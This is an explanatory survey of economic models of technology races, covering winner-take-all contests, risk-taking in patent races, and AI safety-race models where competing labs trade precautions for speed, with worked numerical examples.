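# Winner-Take-All Prizes, Risk-Taking and Information in Technology Races

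## What do these models mean by a race, by risk and by information?

A technology race is a competition in which several firms, laboratories or states pursue the same technology and the first to arrive takes most of the reward. Economists have built mathematical models of such races since the late 1970s, at first to study firms competing for a patent. Newer models, many written with artificial intelligence (AI) in mind, add the possibility that the technology causes a disaster, which haste makes more likely. The concern in both groups of models is that a prize for the winner alone may push competitors to gamble, or to neglect safety, more than they otherwise would. Whether it does depends on how much better it is to win than to lose, and on what the competitors know about one another.

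Two teams, A and B, are building the same machine. Each starts with a fixed capability c, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, the probability that its machine works without disaster if that team wins. Precautions take time, so a team's performance is k = c − s, and the team with the higher performance finishes first. Suppose A has capability 0.7 and B has 0.6. If both take every precaution (s = 1), A wins by 0.1. If B lowers its safety level to 0.8, B wins by 0.1, but its machine has a one-in-five chance of ruining both teams. This set-up comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several later models keep most of this set-up and change one part.

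### Contests and equilibria

Economists call this sort of game a contest. Players compete for a prize, and each player's chance of winning depends on its performance relative to the others'. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, list advertising, lawsuits, election campaigns, sports and wars among the applications, alongside patent races. In most of these, contestants improve their performance by spending money or labour, which they use up whether or not they win. A team in the safety race improves its performance by accepting danger, and its own carelessness can harm it only if it wins, because nobody switches on the loser's machine.

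To predict what the players will do, theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, although one friend ends up at the shop they like less. A game can therefore have several equilibria. An equilibrium also need not be the outcome that any player likes best.

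If each team cares only about winning, it is not an equilibrium for A to take full precautions while B stands at 0.8. A can drop to 0.85 and retake the lead, which gives B a reason to drop again. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium through a long series of small cuts in precautions, each made in response to the other team's last cut.

When each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, a strategy is a rule that assigns a safety level to every capability the team might have. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which extends Nash equilibrium to players with private information, each team's rule gives it the highest average payoff over the rival's possible capabilities, given the rival's rule.

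### From performance to a chance of winning

Armstrong and colleagues use the all-or-nothing rule: the team with the higher performance wins for certain, however small its lead. The main alternative is the logistic rule,

Pr(i wins) = exp(m k_i) / (exp(m k_i) + exp(m k_j)),

where k_i and k_j are the two performances and m is the decisiveness of the race. Dividing through by the numerator gives 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k_i − k_j))), so only the difference between the performances matters. (That is also why it does no harm that A and B, at full safety, have the negative performances −0.3 and −0.4.) With m = 1, a lead of 0.1 wins 52.5 per cent of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. With m = 10 the same lead wins 73 per cent of the time, and with m = 100 it wins more than 99.99 per cent of the time. At m = 0 the race is a pure lottery. As m grows without limit the logistic rule turns into the all-or-nothing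 rule.

*Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) introduced the logistic rule as an alternative to an older formula based on the ratio of the two sides' efforts. Under the ratio formula, a side that commits no effort has no chance against an opponent who commits any, while the logistic rule still gives it some chance. The logistic curve is also steepest where the two sides are level, so a little extra performance has the largest effect on the chance of winning when the race is close.

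Another way to derive the same formula is to suppose that each team's final result is its performance plus luck, and that the better result wins. Jia and colleagues explain that if the luck follows the extreme value distribution, which has a bell-shaped but lopsided curve, the chances of winning are exactly logistic. A high m then means that luck is small relative to performance. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), who put the logistic rule into the safety race in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, expect m to be low when researchers must search a wide space of ideas for one that works, and high when the new technology is a refinement of an existing one.

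A value of m can be interpreted only alongside the units of performance, because the odds of winning depend on the product of decisiveness and lead. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, measures leads in months and sets decisiveness at 0.075 per month. Although this is much smaller than the values above, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A laboratory one year ahead of two level rivals therefore wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third if it had no lead.

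The plain logistic rule is also limited because it assumes that somebody always wins. Roussel and colleagues write the rule with σ, which equals 1/m and measures luck in who gets there first. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligent AI is possible at all, but it cannot represent that in their formula, because the two chances of winning add up to one at every value of σ. To allow for a race that nobody wins, a modeller has to add something to the rule, such as a constant in the denominator, as in one of the variants that Jia and colleagues review.

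### Spread risk and disaster risk

Risk has two meanings in this literature. Spread risk is the variability of a competitor's own result, which the competitor can choose by picking a safer or bolder project. Disaster risk is the probability that the technology harms all competitors.

Spread risk can help a contestant who trails by one point with one move left. A safe project leaves the score unchanged, while a bold project adds or subtracts two points with equal probability. The average score is the same, but the bold project raises the chance of winning from zero to one half, and its downside does no harm because losing by three points is no worse than losing by one. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) analyses winner-take-all contests with risky moves of this general kind. In a closely related model by Anderson and Cabral (2007), players can influence only the variance of their position, not its mean.

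By contrast, B's cut from full safety to 0.8 is certain to raise its performance by 0.2, so its place in the race becomes no more variable. But if B wins, there is now a one-in-five chance that both teams lose everything.

For this reason, a theorem about one kind of risk does not carry over to the other. When a contestant gambles on its own result, any increase in its chance of winning comes from its rival's chance, and the prize survives. A disaster destroys the prize and anything the loser would have kept. So a laggard with nothing to lose from a bold project may have a good deal to lose from a dangerous one, as long as a rival's safe victory is worth something to it. The two risks can also affect society differently. If the public benefits only from the best result, it may gain when the laggard gambles. In the points example, with the rival at 1, the best score averages 1.5 if the laggard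 gambles and 1 if it does not. A higher chance of disaster brings no comparable benefit.

Models of disaster risk differ in where the risk comes from. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions matter, and only once, when the winner puts the technology to use. Emery-Xu and colleagues start with the same assumption and later let the loser's precautions matter too. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn have firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI).

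In other models, progress itself creates the danger, and competitors cannot choose how much effort to put into safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the leading firm's technology carries a hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster strikes given that it has not struck yet. The disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and the danger disappears once both firms stop advancing. In Gan's model, each laboratory's research adds to a common hazard, and a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys every laboratory's stake. Gan notes that a hazard of 1 per cent a month amounts to a probability of about 11 per cent over a year.

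Some risks fit neither description. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants could take unsafe actions that brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. They did not gamble their position to gain speed, and the setback did not affect their rival. The behaviour observed is therefore evidence about disaster risk only by analogy.

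### What winning, losing and disaster are worth

Armstrong and colleagues place every outcome on one scale. To a team, a safe win is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is the winner's advantage, a number from 0 to 1. They call e enmity, but even two firms on good terms have a high e if the loser of their race gets almost nothing. At e = 0, a team does not mind who wins. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give the example of e = 0.4, where a rival's win is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster and so is worth 0.6.

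When e = 1, a team's payoff is 0 if a rival wins, the same as in a disaster. A team that had already lost the race would therefore give up nothing to prevent a disaster. This assumption is much stronger than the everyday phrase "winner-take-all" suggests, since a firm that loses its whole market to a competitor would normally still prefer that to a disaster that also strikes its owners and staff. Armstrong and colleagues note that e could exceed 1 for teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival win, but they leave such cases out.

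Since a team does not know in advance which outcome will occur, it maximises an average:

expected payoff of i = s_i × Pr(i wins) + (1 − e) × s_j × Pr(j wins).

If A stays at full safety under the all-or-nothing rule and B is equally careful, B loses and receives 1 − e. If B cuts its safety to 0.8, it wins and receives 0.8 on average. The cut therefore raises B's expected payoff whenever e is above 0.2. Under the logistic rule with e = 1, the same cut lowers B's expected payoff from 0.475 to 0.42 when m = 1, and raises it from 0.27 to 0.58 when m = 10. These calculations hold A's safety fixed, so they show B's incentive but not where the race ends up.

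Roussel and colleagues object that on a scale ending at 0, disaster is no worse than a rival's supremacy. They keep payoffs of 1 for a safe win and 1 − W for a rival's safe win, but give disaster a payoff of −C, where C can exceed 1. However, adding C to every payoff and dividing by 1 + C leaves every choice the same and restores the original scale, with e = W/(1 + C). For example, a race with W = 1 and C = 1 is equivalent to the original race with e = 0.5.

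As the conversion shows, e is the loss from being beaten as a fraction of the loss from a disaster. A competitor that comes to fear the disaster more has a lower e, even if the prize has not changed. Gan's payoffs convert in the same way. In Gan's main calibration, the prize is worth three times what every surviving laboratory keeps whether it wins or loses, so a loser ends up with a quarter of the winner's total, and e is 0.75.

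### Who knows what

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team draws its capability independently and uniformly at random between 0 and μ, the capability range. Safety can change a team's performance by at most 1, so cutting corners can overturn almost any lead when μ is small but achieves little when μ is large, because capability then decides most races. All teams know μ, e and the rule for winning, and each chooses its safety level without seeing the others' choices. The three information structures differ only in who knows the capabilities.

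With no information, no competitor knows any capability, including its own, so a strategy is a single safety level. Armstrong and colleagues argue that this came close to describing AI research when they wrote, because organisations knew their resources well enough but not how hard the problem was or which route would lead to a solution. Emery-Xu and colleagues regard the no-information case as a lower bound on what real states know.

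With private information, each team knows only its own capability, and its safety level can depend on that. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which operated in closed cities that most maps left out. With public information, every team knows all the capabilities, and each team's choice depends on the gap between leader and laggard. States can reveal their capabilities deliberately, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953, or spies can uncover them.

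True information can make the outcome of a race worse once it is known. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "information hazard" covers such cases.

Not knowing the teams' capabilities is different from the luck that m describes and from not knowing what a rival is doing. Two teams may know everything about each other's strength and still have little idea who will win when m is low. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms start level and both know it, but one firm may not see in time whether the other has stopped.

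### Symbols

The same quantity appears under different letters in different papers, and some letters change their meaning from one paper to the next.

| Quantity | Symbol | In other notation |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's advantage | e | η in Emery-Xu and colleagues; W in Roussel and colleagues, with e = W/(1 + C) |
| Decisiveness | m | 1/σ in Roussel and colleagues; k in Hirshleifer's logistic rule; μ in Jia and colleagues; κ, per month, in Gan |
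| Capability | c | x in Emery-Xu and colleagues |
| Capability range | μ | the same in Armstrong, Emery-Xu and Bova, each with colleagues |
| Performance | k | "score" in Bova and colleagues |
| Safety level | s | the same in most papers, but in Gan s is the share of computing power that goes to safety research |

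## Does a prize for the winner alone make contestants gamble more?

If only the winner gets a prize, a contestant may take risks it would refuse if its pay rose in proportion to its results. In this section, gambling means taking spread risk. Whether gambling improves a contestant's chance of winning depends first on how many rivals it has.

### Equal contestants

If two contestants' results are independent and follow normal distributions (symmetric bell curves) with the same average, each contestant wins half the time. This remains true if one triples its standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a result from the average, because the gap between the two results is still symmetric around zero. Neither contestant therefore has a reason to gamble, even though the winner takes everything.

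With three or more contestants, one can raise its chance of winning by taking more risk than its rivals. Suppose one of n contestants adopts an enormous spread while the others stay close to the average. Its result is above all the others about half the time and below them all the other half, so it wins with a probability of almost 1/2, compared with 1/n if it had the same spread as the rest. In a field of ten, its chance rises from 10 per cent to nearly 50 per cent, and the chance of each of the other nine drops to about 5.6 per cent. Smaller increases also help. Among three contestants, one with a standard deviation of 3 wins 43 per cent of the time if its rivals have a standard deviation of 1. If the rivals widen their spreads to match, the advantage disappears and each contestant again wins a third of the time.

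Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004), in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, give a rule for contests with any number of prizes. If fewer than half of the contestants win a prize, a riskier performance improves a contestant's chances, and if more than half win one, a safer performance does. (One prize between two contestants is exactly half, which is why spread made no difference there.)

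In a large field, whether taking more risk helps a contestant depends on where the cut-off for a prize lies. If the top 10 per cent win and results have a standard deviation of 1, the cut-off is 1.28 above the average. A contestant that doubles the spread of its results raises its chance of a prize from 10 per cent to 26. If the top 90 per cent win, the cut-off is 1.28 below the average, and doubling the spread reduces the chance of a prize from 90 per cent to 74.

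The rule also applies to correlation. When prizes are few, a contestant does better if its result moves independently of the others', for example because it pursues an idea that nobody else is trying. When prizes are many, it does better if its result moves with theirs. Gaba and colleagues also find that the choice of spread is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do, so all contestants gamble when few can win. In *Grind or Gamble?*, a laboratory study by Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2020), subjects likewise invested more in spread when the winner took all.

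### Lopsided gambles and the survival of risk-takers

Many gambles are not symmetric like those discussed so far. *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999) compares a certain result of 1 with two lotteries that also average 1. The first lottery gives 1.5 with a probability of two thirds and 0 otherwise, so it beats the certain 1 two times out of three. The second has a wider spread, giving 2.5 with a probability of one third and 0.25 otherwise, but it loses to the certain 1 two times out of three. In a contest between two, a gamble's value depends on how often it beats the rival's result, not by how much. A likely small gain at the risk of an unlikely large loss is therefore a good gamble, and a long shot is a bad one. But the long shot beats the first lottery five times out of nine, so none of the three options usually beats both of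 the others.

Dekel and Scotchmer use such lotteries to examine the old conjecture that winner-take-all competition for patents or mates breeds risk-takers. In their main model, a very large population splits at random into groups of m, and each member plays its inherited lottery. The member with the best result leaves m offspring, who play the same lottery, and the others leave none. A type takes over the population if its players win more than their share in every possible mixed group. When the groups are pairs, cautious players, who take the certain 1, meet this condition against players of the long shot, and the risk-takers die out.

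The long shot disappears in pairs but takes over in groups of five or more. If four members of a group of five play the long shot and one plays safe, the safe player wins only when all four gambles fail. The probability of that is (2/3)⁴, or 19.8 per cent, just under the safe player's fair share of 20 per cent. When fewer members gamble, those who do exceed their fair share by more.

In Dekel and Scotchmer's terms, one lottery "tail dominates" another if it is more likely to exceed some level and at least as likely to exceed every higher level. Their general result is that players of a lottery that tail dominates all the others take over in large enough groups, because only exceptional results win there.

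Selection for risk-takers is weaker when the whole population competes in a single contest than when it competes in random groups. Suppose one type scores 1 or 2 and the other scores 0 or 2, each with equal probability. In random groups the first type takes over, because in some groups nobody scores 2 and a 1 then beats a 0. In a single contest among a large population, somebody almost certainly scores 2, and a tie-break among those who did picks the winner. The difference between 1 and 0 then hardly ever matters, and if mutations are rare, the population alternates between the two types for about equally long periods. To prove that a type prevails in this setting, Dekel and Scotchmer need a stricter condition, that it sometimes achieves results the other type never can.

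They call their evidence that human males inherited a taste for risk in this way "at best indirect". For technology races, the results on group size matter more. A race between two or three laboratories resembles the small groups, where a wider spread is no advantage in itself.

### Leader and laggard

Races seldom start level. Suppose that the leader's average is higher than the laggard's by d and that results are normal and independent. Then

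Pr(laggard wins) = Φ(−d / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard deviations and Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with average 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. With d = 1 and both standard deviations at 1, the laggard wins 24 per cent of the time. If it raises its own standard deviation to 3, it wins 38 per cent of the time. A still wider spread brings it closer to one half but never past it. With symmetric results, then, gambling can shrink the leader's advantage but cannot overturn it.

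The leader wins unless something unusual happens, so it wants as little luck in the contest as possible. If it also raised its standard deviation to 3, its chance of winning would fall from 62 per cent to 59. But caution does little to offset the laggard's gamble, because even if the leader's own result were certain, it would win only 63 per cent of the time. Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, also advise contestants to maximise variability in a weak position and minimise it in a strong one, though they find cases where an intermediate level is best.

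A leader can protect its lead better by copying the laggard than by playing safe. Rtischev (2008), in *Risk-Bearing in a Winner-Take-All Contest*, cites a comparison with sailing that Aron and Lazear made in 1990. The boat in front should follow the course of the boat behind, even if its crew believes another course is faster, because the same wind then moves both boats and the gap between them changes little. In the example above, suppose the leader takes up a project like the laggard's, so that both have a standard deviation of 3 and their results have a correlation of 0.9. Both competitors are then gambling, and the leader wins 77 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent if it stays with its safe project.

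In Rtischev's own model, the leader gambles defensively even when the two gambles are independent. Suppose a rich player has 5, a poor player has 3, and each may bet on a lottery that returns the bet plus twice its value with probability 0.3. On average, a bet loses 10 per cent. The poor player bets slightly more than 1, so that a win takes its total just past 5. If the rich player does nothing, it loses the prize 30 per cent of the time. If the rich player also makes a tiny bet, it stays ahead when both win, so the poor player's chance of taking the prize falls to 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 per cent. Rtischev obtains this outcome when the players take turns and can only raise their bets. If they bet simultaneously, there is no equilibrium in which each makes a definite bet.

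### Public and private standings

In a longer race, contestants can change their spread as they go, and seeing one another's progress affects their choices. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004) studies two players who both watch a running score of who is ahead and by how much. Each player continuously receives a payoff that rises with its lead, within fixed limits, and can change only the variance of the score.

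Patient players in this model take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead, because the payoff has a minimum and a maximum. A player far behind already earns close to the minimum, so it would lose little from another setback but could gain a lot from a run of luck. A player far ahead earns close to the maximum, so it could gain little from taking risks and lose a lot.

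Cabral and Anderson also give a condition under which both players gamble while the score is close, so that one of them soon takes a clear lead. This could suit both players. For example, two tied firms might undercut each other until each earns 2, while a clear leader would earn 10 and the other firm nothing. Either firm would then prefer an even chance of 10 or nothing to staying tied.

*Hail Mary Pass* models a race in which two players can quit or choose between a safe move, which makes steady progress, and a risky one, which may be faster or slower on average. Both players see the standings and pay running costs, and only the player in front can win at any moment. If both play safe, the gap never closes, and the follower pays its costs for nothing. The follower therefore takes the risky move, however slow that move is on average, and quits once the gap becomes too wide. The leader always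 plays safe if the risky move is slower on average. If the risky move is somewhat faster, the leader takes it when the follower is close to quitting, to try to drive the follower out.

In *Gambling in Contests*, Seel and Strack (2012) model a contest without public standings. One of their examples is a casino tournament in which each player starts with the same number of chips, gambles unobserved and can stop at any time. Whoever finishes with the most chips wins the prize, and a player who runs out must stop. In the model, each player's holding follows a Brownian motion (a continuous random walk) with spread σ and a drift, or average change per unit of time, that is usually negative.

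Somebody playing for money would stop at once if the odds were unfavourable, but in the tournament it cannot be an equilibrium for everybody to do so. Suppose that each player starts with 100, that σ is 1 and the drift is −0.01, and that everybody else stops immediately. A player who continues until reaching either 101 or zero will reach 101, and win, about 98 per cent of the time. Stopping at any other predictable level also fails, because a rival can aim just above it.

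In equilibrium, the players therefore stop at unpredictable levels, spread out so that no rival gains by stopping earlier or later. With two players and no drift, the final holding is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and twice the starting amount, a special case that Feng and Hobson (2016), in *Gambling in contests with random initial law*, also describe. With n players who each start with x₀, the probability of finishing with x or less is

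F(x) = (x / (n x₀))^(1/(n−1)), for x up to n x₀.

In a tournament of ten players, each has an even chance of finishing with less than 2 per cent of the amount it started with, while the luckiest can finish with almost ten times the amount it started with.

Players can lose more on average when the odds are slightly unfavourable than when they are much worse. With two players, a starting amount of 100 and σ = 1, Seel and Strack's formula implies an average loss of about 1.5 per player when the drift is −0.1. When the drift is −0.01, the average loss is about 8.6, because the players gamble for much longer. The loss in this example is largest at a drift of roughly −0.009. The published version, *Gambling in contests* (Seel and Strack, 2013), likewise describes an intermediate negative drift as the worst case.

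If the players know they start with unequal amounts, the poorer one gambles more here too. Suppose they start with 100 and 60 and there is no drift. The poorer player first gambles until it has either 100 or nothing, and it has a 60 per cent chance of reaching 100. If it gets there, it plays as its rival does and has an even chance of winning, so it wins 30 per cent of the time overall.

Public standings mainly change how a leader behaves. In Cabral and Anderson's model, a leader can see that it is well ahead and plays safe to keep its lead. In Seel and Strack's contest, players cannot see their rivals' results, so a lucky player never knows whether it has a lead to protect. Players may even prefer to keep their results hidden. Some online casinos show a leaderboard that updates with a delay, and Seel and Strack point out that players should then wait until close to the end to gamble, so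 that nobody sees their results in time. The final outcome is the same as with no leaderboard.

The two models differ in more than information. Cabral and Anderson's players earn continuously and can gamble without lowering their average, while Seel and Strack's players compete for a single prize and can stop. Seel and Strack's result also requires each player to see its own progress. They note that two players who had to fix their stopping dates in advance would stop at once if the drift were negative. Playing until a fixed date gives a roughly symmetric result with a lower average, which wins less than half the time against a rival who stops immediately. A player who can watch its own holding can instead accept a small chance of ruin in exchange for a likely small gain, and this lopsided gamble works against a single rival.

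### Effort and the division of prizes

Contestants can also improve their average result by working harder. In the model in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002), they choose both their average output, which takes effort to raise, and the spread of their output, which they can change without effort. In the only equilibrium, they take excessive risks and make little effort.

The reason is that luck makes effort less effective. For two equal contestants with normally distributed results and standard deviation σ, a little extra effort raises the chance of winning at a rate of 1/(2σ√π). This is 0.28 per unit of output when σ = 1 and 0.09 when σ = 3. If contestants choose their spread before they start to work, both prefer a wide one, because each still wins half the time with less effort, and only the organiser loses. Hvide proposes giving the highest prize to the contestant with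 the most moderate output. An extreme result then no longer wins, and high effort with low risk can be an equilibrium.

*Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) extends this analysis to players who overestimate how much their ability contributes to their output. They may take less risk than rational players. This fits a leader's incentives, since players who believe they are ahead want luck to matter less.

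Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, judge winner-take-all prizes more favourably. They illustrate their model with the Rainhill Trials of 1829, in which the Liverpool and Manchester railway sought the best locomotive design. One entry, Cycloped, used a horse and was fairly predictable. Another, Novelty, had a radical design that could have produced unprecedented power or failed badly. The winner, Rocket, combined several recent innovations. In the model, each contestant chooses how much effort to make and can take any gamble that leaves its average output unchanged and never takes its output below zero. The organiser divides a fixed prize budget among the contestants by rank.

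Without gambling, the division that brings out the most effort depends on costs. If each further unit of effort costs more than the last (convex costs), a winner-take-all prize yields the least effort on average. It leads contestants to vary their effort widely, and very high effort is disproportionately expensive. If they can gamble freely, they can let luck provide the variation and settle on a single level of effort x, which satisfies

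x c′(x) = 1/n,

where c′(x) is the cost of a little more effort and the whole budget is 1. The division of the prizes does not appear in this equation, so winner-take-all does as well as any other scheme but no better. If further effort becomes cheaper (concave costs), winner-take-all brings out strictly more effort than any other division. Kim and colleagues show that it also maximises average effort when costs are convex at first and then concave, or the reverse.

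Gambling can lower effort, even though winner-take-all does best when contestants can gamble. Suppose that effort x costs x² and that three contestants compete for a budget of 1. Without gambling, average effort is 0.50 if the winner takes all and 0.56 if the top two share the budget equally. With gambling, it is 0.41 under either scheme. But with ten contestants and a single prize, gambling raises average effort from 0.18 to 0.22. Each contestant also makes a net gain on average, because it wins 0.1 and its effort costs only 0.05. *Gambling in Contests* (2022), by Ryvkin and colleagues (not Seel and Strack's paper of the same title), describes such gains in both effort and earnings.

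Much of the contrast with Hvide's result arises because output cannot fall below zero. A contestant who wants a chance of a very high result therefore has to raise its average output first, which takes effort. In the example with normally distributed output, a contestant can widen the spread of its output without extra effort.

The result for convex costs also depends on the assumption that taking more risk adds no cost. Kim and colleagues conclude that if riskier projects cost more, winner-take-all produces less effort than any other division of the prize. If avoiding errors costs more, as in manufacturing, they find that winner-take-all is strictly best. In *Distributional Competition*, Whitmeyer (2026) lets contestants choose the whole probability distribution of their output, at a cost that depends on the distribution. For a broad class of costs, he finds that more unequal prizes raise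 average output and make it riskier.

An organiser's choice of prizes therefore depends on which results the organiser values. Kim and colleagues note that an organiser who values high output but dislikes variability may want to share the prizes more evenly, whatever the shape of the effort costs. *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (2021) examines Seel and Strack's contest, where players cannot work harder but can gamble for longer. It shows that when the odds are unfavourable, an organiser who cares about the average player can limit the losses with less competitive rewards, because players then stop sooner. For an organiser who benefits only from the top performer, winner-take-all is always the best scheme, because the wider spread of results raises the top result by more than the unfavourable odds lower it.

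## Do patent races choose riskier research than society would want?

A patent race resembles a contest whose organiser benefits only from the top performer. Once one firm has found a drug or a manufacturing process, a rival's later discovery of the same thing adds little. Society therefore gains from the earliest or best success, so it too wants firms to take some risks that widen the range of outcomes. Risk-taking becomes excessive only when a firm gains more from it than society does, because the firm may then fund risky research that is worth less to society than it costs.

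### Prize taken from the rival

Suppose two firms each choose between a safe project, which finishes in year 5, and a bold one, which finishes in year 1 or year 9 with equal probability. The first to finish captures the technology's whole value to society, and the firms split it if they tie. At a discount rate of 0.1, a value of 1 is worth 0.905 today if it arrives in year 1, 0.607 in year 5 and 0.407 in year 9.

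If the rival is bold, a firm that plays safe wins only when the rival takes nine years, so its expected payoff is 0.303. Going bold as well raises its payoff to 0.390, a gain of about 0.087. Society's expected value rises only from 0.756 to 0.780, a gain of about 0.025. The other 0.062 of the firm's gain is prize taken from the rival. For example, if both firms finish in year 1, the firm gets half the prize even though the second success adds nothing for society.

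Suppose a bold project costs 0.05 more than a safe one. A firm facing a bold rival pays the extra cost, although society gains only half that amount. Against a safe rival, going bold adds 0.149 to both the firm's payoff and society's, because the rival still wins half the time on average. Each firm therefore goes bold whatever the other does, but society would prefer one bold project and one safe one. Society is still better off with the race than with two safe projects.

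In this example, the firms' choices differ from what society would want only if the extra cost of a bold project lies between 0.025 and 0.087. If the cost is lower, both firms choose bold projects, and society would want both to do so. If it is higher, up to 0.149, only one firm chooses a bold project, which is also what society would want.

### Symmetric and lopsided dates

Economists in the 1980s disagreed about whether markets lead firms to take too much or too little risk in research. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, concluded that competition may make research too fast but not risky enough. Klette and de Meza (1986), in *Is the Market Biased Against Risky R&D?*, showed that in winner-take-all races with a symmetric distribution of invention dates, firms never take less risk than is socially optimal and may take more. The example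 above also has symmetric dates, and its result is consistent with theirs.

Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986) found in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* that the gap between the risks firms choose and those society would want depends on risk aversion and on how skewed, or lopsided, the distribution of discovery dates is. Three bold projects, each taking five years on average, illustrate the effect of skewness. The table shows the changes in expected value when one firm switches from the safe project to each bold one while its rival stays safe.

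| Bold project | Firm's gain | Rival's gain | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 or year 9, equally likely | 0.149 | 0 | 0.149 |
| Year 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise year 6 | −0.122 | 0.182 | 0.060 |
| Year 4 with probability 0.8, otherwise year 9 | 0.233 | −0.182 | 0.051 |

The long shot at year 1 beats the safe rival only one time in five, so the firm loses by choosing it. Society gains, because the rival's technology still arrives in year 5 if the long shot fails. Society would do best if both firms took the long shot, which would raise its expected value from 0.607 to 0.677, but each firm prefers the safe project whatever the other does. By contrast, the firm values the project that usually finishes a year early far more than society does, because most of the firm's gain comes from overtaking a rival who would have finished soon afterwards.

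Risk aversion can also make the market too cautious. Suppose each firm values a payoff at its square root, a common way to model risk aversion. If both choose the safe project, each receives half the prize, worth 0.303, for certain. If one switches to the risky project, which takes one or nine years, it receives 0.905 half the time and nothing otherwise, which it values the same as a certain 0.226. Both firms may therefore stay with the safe project, even though a switch by one of them would add 0.149 to society's expected value. Both may also choose the risky project, because the safe project's payoff is no longer certain when the rival takes the risky one.

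### How much weight lies in the upper tail

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, reached a conclusion close to Klette and de Meza's under a different condition. They describe each project by the value x of its result, which can stand for quality or for speed. Society receives the larger of the two firms' results, x₁ and x₂, and the winner is paid the full value of its own result. When firm 1 wins, its reward can be divided into two parts:

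x₁ = (x₁ − x₂) + x₂.

Society gains only the first part, the improvement over what firm 2 would have supplied anyway. The second part is value firm 1 takes from firm 2. A firm has too strong an incentive to switch to a riskier project if the switch raises the expected amount it takes from its rival.

Dasgupta and Maskin illustrate the incentive with an example in which a rival's result is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 5. A firm can choose a project with the same range or one spread evenly from 3 to 6. The average is 4.5 in both cases, and each firm wins half the time in both. But with the wider project, the firm beats some of the rival's best results and loses to some of its worst, so the rival trades valuable wins for less valuable ones. The firm's expected payoff rises by 0.278 and society's by 0.222, while the rival's falls by 0.056.

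Their theorem requires enough probability in the upper tail. If f(x) is the probability density of a firm's result, then x·f(x) must rise with x, so the density may fall as results improve, but more slowly than 1/x. If excellent results are too rare, the rival's losses at the top may no longer outweigh its gains at the bottom.

The theorem also assumes that riskier projects cost more. If they didn't, both the firms and society would choose the widest spread available, so the firms' excessive incentive to take risks would not affect which project they choose. The same is true in the example of years 1, 5 and 9 when risk adds no cost.

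### Duplication of research

Researchers who take large risks can still all choose the same risky approach. The sociologist Robert Merton called discoveries that several teams make independently "multiples". Dasgupta and Maskin cite an estimate, from a history of the transistor, that perhaps 25 organisations could have made one by the end of 1947 if they had merely known it was possible. Parallel research need not be wasteful, since any one project may fail, but it protects against failure only to the extent that the projects don't fail together.

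Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 1, which they share equally if both succeed. A familiar approach works with probability 0.5, and if both firms use it, they succeed or fail together. An unusual approach works with probability 0.3, independently of the familiar one. If its rival uses the familiar approach, a firm has an expected payoff of 0.25 from copying it and 0.225 from trying the unusual one, so it copies. If it tried the unusual approach instead, the probability that at least one firm succeeds would rise from 0.5 to 0.65.

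In this example, most of the benefit of variety goes to the rival, whose expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.425 because it would more often succeed alone. The firm ignores that benefit when it chooses. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that competing firms choose projects that are too similar when each project either succeeds or fails and unusual projects are less likely to succeed. They prove the same for projects with a continuous range of results, if unusual projects cost more and the distributions meet certain symmetry conditions.

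Bhattacharya and Mookherjee found no such bias, because in their model neither firms nor society care about correlation for its own sake. The two papers differ mainly in what they assume about unusual research. Dasgupta and Maskin note that if a firm can move away from its rival's approach without a higher cost or a lower chance of success, both private and social interests favour projects that are as different as possible. Duplication becomes a problem when an unusual project costs more or is less likely to succeed, because the firm that chooses it bears the whole disadvantage while its rival receives part of the benefit.

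Letina's *The road not taken* finds that more intense competition increases the variety of projects and reduces duplication, whereas a merger reduces both variety and duplication. It still finds too little variety in research on production processes in a large class of models where firms sell identical goods. It recommends that governments direct subsidies towards projects with high development costs and high potential payoffs.

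### When boldness means a lower chance of success

All the bold projects in the table finish eventually. But a firm may have to choose between a modest invention that is likely to succeed and a great one that is unlikely to. Its choice affects how often it takes business from others, as well as how much it earns when it succeeds.

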